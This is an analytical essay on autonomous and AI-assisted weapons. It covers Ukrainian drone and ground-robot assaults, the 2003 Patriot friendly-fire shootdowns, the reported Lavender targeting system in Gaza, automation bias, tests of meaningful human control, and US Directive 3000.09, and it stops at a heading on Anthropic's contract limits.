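In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only machines. The brigade's commander had given the units a week to organise the attack, according to The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). They rehearsed it three times and moved the machines to their starting points two days ahead. Around 30 machines attacked on the ground and in the air, while dozens of others were used for surveillance. Some ground robots carried machine guns, and others carried explosives to detonate beside Russian shelters. The assault lasted an hour or two, and infantry then moved in and held the position.

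Each machine had its own pilot, who operated it remotely. Just under 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, or about three for every attacking machine. An infantry assault on the same position might not have needed more people, but many of them would have been exposed to Russian fire.

Planners interviewed for UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* said that Russian mortars and drones failed to destroy any of the ground robots, but two got stuck in the mud. These accounts come from the brigade's own soldiers, who had reason to be proud of the operation. Even the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* relied on a brigade spokesperson.

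In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used remotely operated robots against a trench in the Kharkiv region. The Ukrainian army had already lost soldiers trying to storm it, the officer in charge said in an article carried by the Deccan Herald. Each robot looked like a small garden wagon and held 30 kilograms of explosives. A flying drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, then one robot drove in and exploded while the others waited. A cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" appeared above the trench. Two Russian soldiers climbed out, and flying drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Infantry entered only afterward, Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reported that July.

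A more destructive attack followed in Kupiansk in late February 2026. Russian soldiers were using a school there to store ammunition and shelter a drone team, and had hung nets over the windows to keep flying drones out. Khartiia sent ground robots through a snowstorm at night. One fired rockets to drive the soldiers away from the windows. Two others, at least one of them carrying more than 225 kilograms of explosives, then blew up in or beside the building, which collapsed on at least nine soldiers. The operators controlled the robots through radio relays from a city far behind the front.

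In April, President Zelensky said that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Deccan Herald article links this to the 2025 trench attack, so it may not have been a new operation. Even after robots capture a position, soldiers have to go forward to hold it or at least change the batteries, because most ground robots last about 24 hours before they run out of power or the enemy destroys them.

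Ukraine has kept experimenting with ground robots. Lava, Khartiia's specialist unit for such operations, grew from a battalion to a regiment in April, according to UNITED24 Media (2026). By September heavy drones were dropping ground robots behind Russian lines, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*. In November Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian positions without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe did not think the defeat would matter much, because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

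Most ground robots deliver supplies or evacuate wounded soldiers. They completed 203,019 of these missions from January to November 2026, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026). The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. These robots are also operated remotely.

*Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) cites ministry figures showing 9,072 supply and evacuation missions in March. The Deccan Herald article says that robots with explosives, guns or rockets carried out more than 9,000 missions that month. It has probably mislabelled the same number, which could lead readers to mistake supply and evacuation work for a boom in armed robots.

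### Russia's machines

Russia also uses ground robots in large numbers. Ukrainian drones had hit more than 3,000 of them in 2026 by mid-September, including more than 500 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). Armies tend to overcount enemy losses, and a robot that was hit might be repairable. Even half that figure would mean Russia lost more than 1,500 ground robots in under nine months.

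Russia has fitted some of its long-range Geran drones with image-based navigation, as Murdoch reported, though others still depend on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. The designs Kryzhanivska described also select their targets. Much of the public information about them comes from Ukrainians, who examine the wreckage but also want foreign governments to take the threat seriously. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but it may not show whether a person chose its last target.

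Russia also limits what Ukraine gains from its robots by using machines against them. In November 2026, Russian machines stopped 28 Ukrainian ones. This differs from the scenario Johnson imagined in 2003, in which an enemy would waste lives by fighting American machines.

### More attacks by safer soldiers

Ukraine went to war because Russia invaded, and it would have fought with whatever weapons it had. Its experience therefore can't show whether leaders start more wars when their soldiers are safer, but it does show something about how they fight.

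Commanders seem more willing to order attacks that will probably fail when they can use robots. Before the Lyptsi assault, senior officers half expected the Russians to wipe out the machines early on, but they went ahead anyway. Few commanders would send infantry with those expectations. In the failed November attack, 28 robots were lost, whereas a similar infantry attack could have killed dozens of soldiers. Johnson predicted this change with his example of the machine-gun nest. It does not apply to every case, though. Ukraine had already attacked the trench in the Kharkiv region with soldiers, so the robots there may only have replaced another infantry assault.

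Guidance increases the number of successful attacks per soldier. At the rates CSIS reported, a pilot who flies 10 drones a day would hit one or two targets without guidance and seven or eight with it. Learning to use the autonomous functions takes half an hour to a day, so the army can also train more pilots.

That benefits a country under invasion, but it can also multiply mistakes. Suppose one hit in every 100 destroys a civilian vehicle that the pilot mistook for a military one. In 100 days, the pilot would destroy one or two civilian vehicles without guidance and seven or eight with it, although the pilot's judgement was no worse. But only 200 to 300 of the pilot's 1,000 drones would miss with guidance, compared with 800 to 900 without it, and a drone that misses can also kill someone. Guidance is therefore likely to be safer for civilians if the army hits the same number of targets with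 fewer drones, but could be more dangerous if the army hits many more targets.

Robots have clearly spared soldiers, though probably not as many as Zelensky suggested. In a speech quoted by 404 Media, he said that robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months and that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times". But most soldiers who carry ammunition to the front survive the trip. If one trip in 200 would have killed or wounded somebody, the 203,019 missions in 2026 would have prevented about 1,000 casualties. Some of those trips might never have happened without robots, because no commander would have risked a driver. On those trips, the robots may keep soldiers in danger by letting them hold an exposed position for longer.

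The pilots are not completely safe either. An Australian Army Research Centre paper describes drones as killing "at no risk to the operator", which is close to true for a crew in a distant city. But many pilots work near enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them. Khartiia attacked the Kupiansk school partly because a Russian drone team was inside. The new Kargu that STM tested in 2025 is designed to follow radio signals and can find an FPV pilot.

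### Attacks on civilians

Distance from danger has not made all drone crews more careful. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had spent months attacking civilians in and around the city of Kherson with short-range drones. It classed the killings as war crimes and as the crime against humanity of murder. The drones carried cameras, so their operators could see whom they were following.

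These operators were far from their victims and had little reason to fear them. Arkin expected a machine to show more restraint than a frightened soldier because it could wait and look again. The Kherson operators could do both, but they used their cameras to hunt civilians. Fear is only one reason soldiers commit crimes, and removing it doesn't help when the attacker intends to kill civilians. The killings also show that having a person in the loop can do little to protect civilians. Arkin could fairly reply that his governor would have blocked such attacks, but an army that permits them is unlikely to install one.

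### Surrendering to a machine

A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said, "I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier. Only drones." He met Ukrainian soldiers only when he surrendered. A soldier who surrenders to a drone depends on an operator to be watching, understand the gesture and be willing to hold fire. Such a surrender worked in the Kharkiv region, and plenty of footage shows other Russian soldiers surrendering to flying drones.

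In the attack on the school in Kupiansk, one soldier crawled out of the collapsed building and a flying drone killed him. He was a lawful target if he could still fight, but not if his wounds had disabled him or he was trying to surrender. The Ukrainian commander's account in the Deccan Herald does not make clear which was true. The crews were in another city, so the man was no threat to them and they could have waited to find out. But they had nobody nearby to capture him, and if he had escaped, he could have fought again. An attacker may not lawfully kill a person who has surrendered just because nobody is there to take him prisoner.

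Onboard guidance makes surrender harder. If a soldier raises his hands after jamming has cut the drone's link to its pilot, the pilot can't see him or turn the drone away. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, so half a minute without control is not new in war. A munition that searches for fleeing soldiers by itself, as the Kargu-2 may have done in Libya, would make surrender harder still, because there might be nobody watching at any point.

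Such a weapon would have to recognise surrender without help. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Nasu thought, like Wood, that software could detect a soldier dropping a weapon. But he warned that some soldiers may be unable to drop theirs, and that software may fail to recognise someone who is unconscious or has internal injuries. He argued that using a machine while knowing that it cannot spare such people may amount to an illegal order to give no quarter (to take no prisoners). To protect civilians, he recommended that commanders send the machine only where there are none. That doesn't protect wounded soldiers, who are most likely to be where the fighting is.

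## When human supervision fails: Patriot missiles in 2003 and target lists in Gaza

The Russian drone crews who hunted civilians around Kherson could see whom they were killing. Supervision can also fail because people do not know what they are attacking and rely on a machine to identify it. In 2003, American missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their equipment showed incoming missiles. Twenty years later, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli military bombed people in Gaza whose names had come from software, after checks that took about 20 seconds each. In both cases people had the formal power to stop the attacks.

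### How Patriot chooses its targets

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them by flight path and other clues. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier must authorise each launch, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a soldier stops it, so the crew is on the loop.

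Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He thought Safeguard's logic was a poor fit for Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets are much easier to confuse with threats. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle every step. The Army came out of the war very confident in the automation, despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft.

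### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder, the radio with which friendly aircraft identify themselves, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

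The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found many causes. The Patriot software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to match a descending jet. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, though a power failure might have stopped that signal too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew saw little of the wider air picture.

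US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But soldiers who think a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait. By Arkin's reasoning, an uncrewed battery could have held its fire, because waiting would have risked only its radar.

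### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April the equipment showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed this false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newer interceptor switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. This one found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

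Central Command gave a different account in a summary covered by The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports, and the command post ordered two missiles launched.

In Central Command's account, people decided to fire and were wrong about the target, while in Hawley's, nobody decided to fire. Hawley's version seems more likely to explain how the error happened, since Central Command's summary doesn't explain how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. But he was writing a personal essay more than a decade later, and his earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), says only that the F/A-18 was misclassified. In either version, agreement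 between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake.

Nobody seems to have faced serious consequences. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thought was unfair. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

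### Why the crews trusted a false alarm

Patriot did its main job well in Iraq. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. But American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of those, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, traced part of the problem to how rare real targets were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would have been false.

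In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. Hawley found that Patriot's culture emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". The software had misclassified aircraft in Army tests, but little of this information reached the crews. An Army board criticised the training for drilling routines instead of judgement, and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation.

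Better training helps only up to a point. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley came to believe that people are bad at this kind of supervision. They have to stay alert through long periods when the machine is right, then notice the one time it is wrong and work out why before it fires. He concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

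The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications and added oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script. In a more recent friendly-fire case, in December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two of the Navy's own Super Hornets over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, so the case shows more about how crews lose track of what is around them than about automation.

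### Lavender

The Patriot crews had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was on its way, whereas the Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza worked at desks and faced no such threat.

After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home. It had previously reserved this for senior commanders, and it did not know who most of the junior members were. In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation of the software it used to find them. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had been involved in using AI to choose targets. By their account, an attack on a suspected junior militant went like this:

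1. Lavender compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people with data on known militants and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100.
2. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people.
3. An officer checked that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. This took about 20 seconds.
4. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when he entered his family's home.
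5. Officers compared the number of civilians likely to die with a fixed limit, which sources put at 15 or 20 for each junior militant.
6. Aircraft bombed the house, usually with unguided bombs because they were cheaper.

Lavender recommends targets and is not a weapon. People approved the strikes and aircrews carried them out, so Lavender falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system. A ban on such weapons would not cover it. But one officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

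The officers said Lavender wrongly marked police, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because they communicated in ways similar to militants. They said it also marked people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. One source said the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data as if they were Hamas operatives. When there were too few targets for the day, officers lowered the threshold.

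B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is close to Arkin's case for robots, and he may be right about any single judgement. But anger could still influence the people who set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, and another officer thought the policy on casualties "had an element of revenge".

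### The denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that analysts had to verify each target independently and that commanders weighed the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

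The first of these denials is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a lecture from February 2023 in which the colonel who headed AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The lecture doesn't show how carefully officers checked the results, and the colonel insisted that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools.

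The officers' accounts are also unclear about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, while others said the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. They agree that the military later stopped producing junior targets in bulk.

The film *NAZA*, which appeared in September 2026, uses conversations with 24 Israeli military or intelligence whistleblowers, whose testimony the army also rejected, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). These witnesses are also anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had already spoken to Abraham. Still, so many people are unlikely to have invented similar stories.

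Analysts now mostly ask about the system's purpose rather than its existence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the tools had served speed more than accuracy. In an interview with netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in violation of humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argued in November, in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

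### What a 10 percent error rate means for 37,000 people

The reported error rate comes from a check of several hundred of Lavender's targets, in which intelligence staff found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

That number is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true figure between about 2,400 and 5,000. The error rate also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. For example, 20,000 people might have scored above the original threshold, with 10 percent of them wrongly marked, and lowering it might have added 17,000 weaker matches, with 30 percent wrong. The list would then contain 7,100 errors, or 19 percent. The checkers would also have missed some errors if they counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, as the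 training data reportedly did.

The military did not bomb everyone on the list, but the 20-second check could do little to protect people listed by mistake. It removed women, whereas B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

The limit on civilian deaths could matter far more than the error rate. In 100 strikes on 100 marked men, about 10 would be aimed at the wrong person, while a limit of 15 or 20 civilians per strike would permit 1,500 to 2,000 other deaths. That is the maximum, and many houses would have held fewer people, but even a perfectly accurate list would not have lowered it.

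A longer check was possible. Reviewing all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A team of 100 analysts could finish the longer review in 23 eight-hour days. The military would have had to bomb more slowly, and officers described constant pressure to find more targets.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Experiments show that it can be strong even when the output is random. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people play a drone operator who must quickly judge whether a figure is an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a random answer, and the players could change their own. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, they reversed their decision more often than not. Their accuracy fell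 from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

Knowing about AI doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. Doctors given correct advice by a language model scored about 85 percent on a set of written cases, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 percent. Some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice, since the comparison did not include doctors working alone.

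People can also trust machines too little. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, a task much like a Patriot crew's. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, so a short course could increase an operator's bias. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

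Automation bias explains the Patriot failures better than the failures with Lavender. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained for years to trust the software. They had a minute to decide, and a transponder check seemed to confirm the symbol on their screen. The officers in Gaza, by their own account, knew that about one target in ten was wrong. Their superiors had told them to treat Lavender's output as an order and not to examine why a target had been selected. Teaching those officers about automation bias would have changed very little, because official procedure was to accept the output without examining it.

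### Three tests of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted such control over each attack. The people responsible would need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and why each target had been suggested. A person would have to actively start the attack, and those involved would have to answer for the outcome.

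Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on its autonomy policy, proposed a different set of three elements in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Third, designers have tested the weapon and the military has trained its people well enough for them to control it, which involves years of work before an attack.

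In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, neither of which requires anyone to be at the controls. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

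The table applies all three to Patriot in 2003 and to Lavender as the officers described it.

| Requirement | Patriot | Lavender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Article 36:** information, including why this target | No. Crews saw a symbol and little of the wider airspace | No. Officers did not have to see the reasons or the raw data |
| **Article 36:** positive action by a person | Yes for the Tornado, disputed for the F/A-18 | Yes. An officer approved each target |
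| **Article 36:** people answer for the outcome | Weakly. Inquiries followed, but apparently no punishment | Weakly. Officers applied a policy that others had set |
| **Horowitz and Scharre:** informed, conscious decision | Conscious but misinformed for the Tornado, perhaps no decision for the F/A-18 | Conscious but barely informed |
| **Horowitz and Scharre:** enough knowledge to ensure lawfulness | Arguably for the Tornado, since the rules allowed self-defence | No. Being male does not make someone a fighter |
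| **Horowitz and Scharre:** testing and training | No. Tests had found the fault, but training ignored it | Partly. Staff checked a sample, but officers also changed the threshold |
| **Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven:** tracking | No. The software responded to a flight path that friendly jets could share | Depends on whose reasons count |
| **Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven:** tracing | No for the F/A-18, on Hawley's account | Probably, to the commanders who approved the policy |

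The requirement that a person take a positive action is the easiest to meet, and meeting it is the weakest evidence of human control, since an officer who approved dozens of names a day met it with each approval.

Whether Lavender met the tracking condition depends on which reasons count. If they are those of humanitarian law, which presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, the system failed, because belonging to certain chat groups could raise someone's score. But if commanders wanted many targets quickly and accepted the errors, Lavender responded to their reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so they could reject the second reading, though an army applying their test to itself might accept it.

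By the tracing test, people controlled Lavender better than Patriot, although Lavender contributed to far more deaths. Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, but he was not in the chain of command, and the tactical director who gave the order did not understand what it would do. Whoever approved Lavender's target lists reportedly knew the error rate and chose the limit on civilian deaths. This kind of control helps close the responsibility gap by identifying someone to hold responsible, but it does not make that person show restraint.

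### Whether the phrase is too vague to regulate

A common objection to "meaningful human control" is that nobody can enforce it. The phrase doesn't specify how much information is enough, how many seconds a review should take or which person must understand the system, so governments that disagree about all of this can still endorse it. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise.

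The Patriot system provides evidence for this objection. Hawley writes that air defence systems like it had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used these systems. Officials could claim to meet it as long as there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

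One reply is to replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with limits that can be checked. A rule can restrict how long a weapon stays active, the area it covers, the types of target it may attack and the number of attacks it may make before a person must approve more. The ICRC supports such limits for autonomous weapons. An inspector can use the weapon's settings and logs to check whether the crew kept to the limits, without having to decide whether the crew's understanding was "meaningful".

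The Tornado was following the published speed and height for aircraft returning to its base. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for such flights, and a ban on firing into that corridor would probably have saved the aircraft even with a dead transponder. The drawback is that an enemy missile might come the same way. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force went further and forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Compliance was easy to check, and there were no more shootdowns. Hawley thought the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before permission can, but by luck Iraq fired no more of them.

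Limits on a weapon's area and running time would not constrain Lavender. Equivalent rules would have to apply to the people who approve targets, by setting a minimum review time, capping each officer's daily approvals, and requiring evidence that does not come from the software. Anyone checking the logs would immediately see a 20-second review. An officer could still wait out the minimum time without reading anything, so an army could also add false names to the list and count how many its reviewers caught. Airports test security staff in much the same way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is a man would approve nearly every false name that belonged to a man.

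## US policy on autonomy in weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order, sets rules on who must approve an autonomous weapon before US troops can use it. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop, though people often describe it in those ways. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop a limit stricter than the directive's from its military contracts, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business.

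### What the directive requires

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, after a group led by Paul Scharre had drafted it. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) describes the January 2023 revision as the directive's first major update. The revision kept the basic approach but incorporated the AI principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020 and set up a working group to support the officials who review weapons. Cyber weapons stayed exempt. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who by then ran the responsible Pentagon office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies covered them.

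*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" was flexible because the right level differs between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander who sends a weapon into a small area for an hour, knowing what it will attack there, may have exercised enough judgement even if nobody approves the individual attacks. Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision.

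The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons, depending mostly on who selects the targets. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, identify, track and rank targets, and time the shot, as long as an operator selects the particular targets or a specific group of them, such as one formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a specific group, so a weapon with that instruction is autonomous.

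The table applies these rules to weapons discussed earlier, as if the United States were developing them.

| Weapon | How the directive would treat it | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that a pilot flies into the target by hand | Probably outside it, as a manually guided munition | No |
| Drone that guides itself to a target the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx protecting a crewed ship from missiles | Autonomous and supervised, but exempt | No |
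| Harpy searching for any hostile radar | Autonomous | Yes |
| Robot that selects enemy soldiers by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Landmine | Outside it | No |
| Lavender | Outside it, because it is not a weapon | No |

The exemption for Phalanx covers supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they select objects and not people. It also covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Patriot would qualify when it defends a base against missiles. Exempt weapons don't need approval from the Pentagon's top officials, but they must still meet the directive's standards for testing and training, the areas in which the Army went wrong with Patriot.

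The directive also allows the Pentagon to approve an autonomous weapon that targets people, which the ICRC wants states to prohibit.

### How a new weapon would get approval

Suppose the Army wants a drone called Magpie that circles over an area and uses a camera to find mobile rocket launchers. An operator draws a square 10 kilometres wide and sets a time limit of two hours. Magpie then attacks any launcher it recognises without a person confirming the target.

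1. **Classification.** Magpie is autonomous because its operator chooses a type of target. It is not defending anything nearby, so it isn't exempt. Adding a button that lets the operator call off an attack would not change this.
2. **First review.** Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows human judgement, that Magpie will stay within its area and time limit, and that it will break off or ask an operator if it can't. They also check its protection against failure and tampering, the risk to anything that is not a target, the test plans, compliance with the AI principles and a preliminary legal review.
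3. **Testing.** The Army tries Magpie in realistic conditions, against opponents who use decoys and jamming.
4. **Second review.** Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research, and all three officials must approve it again. This time the Army needs results as well as plans. It must have shown that operators understand the controls, that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly, and that someone will monitor changes that could cause failures. Lawyers must also have completed their full review.
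5. **Later changes.** If the Army wants Magpie to attack trucks as well, or to work in cities after approval for deserts, it will probably need both reviews again.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Suppose that in tests Magpie attacks 95 percent of the launchers it sees and 0.3 percent of the civilian trucks. In a district where it sees 10 launchers and 3,000 trucks, it would attack nine or ten launchers and about nine trucks. The three officials would have to decide whether that was acceptable. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and rules out achieving this by never attacking. Arkin's governor, by contrast, holds fire unless every condition is met.

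The Army could avoid the senior review by requiring a soldier to confirm each of the drone's targets. Magpie would then count as semi-autonomous, even if the soldier had only two seconds to look. The directive's rules on training and clear controls would still apply, and a two-second check might well violate them. But the three officials would not have to review Magpie, even though this kind of supervision failed in Gaza.

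The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the Defense Department must still test the weapon and review its legality.

Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either the Pentagon had built nothing that qualified in its first seven years under the policy, or it had used classifications or waivers to avoid the review. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

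### What Congress has required

The 2023 text was still in force in March 2026 and seems to have remained so since. In July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions. President Trump had ordered the military in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*), and Hegseth then put a single manager in charge of uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Neither change replaces the directive, which applies to every combatant command and would therefore also bind the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

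Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. No waiver seems to be public, but the Pentagon does not have to publish these notices.

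None of these provisions restricts what an autonomous weapon may do. In the current bill, for 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposes a robotic warfare command. This proposal concerns who organises robotic forces, and would not by itself change the standards for their weapons.

### Anthropic's two limits

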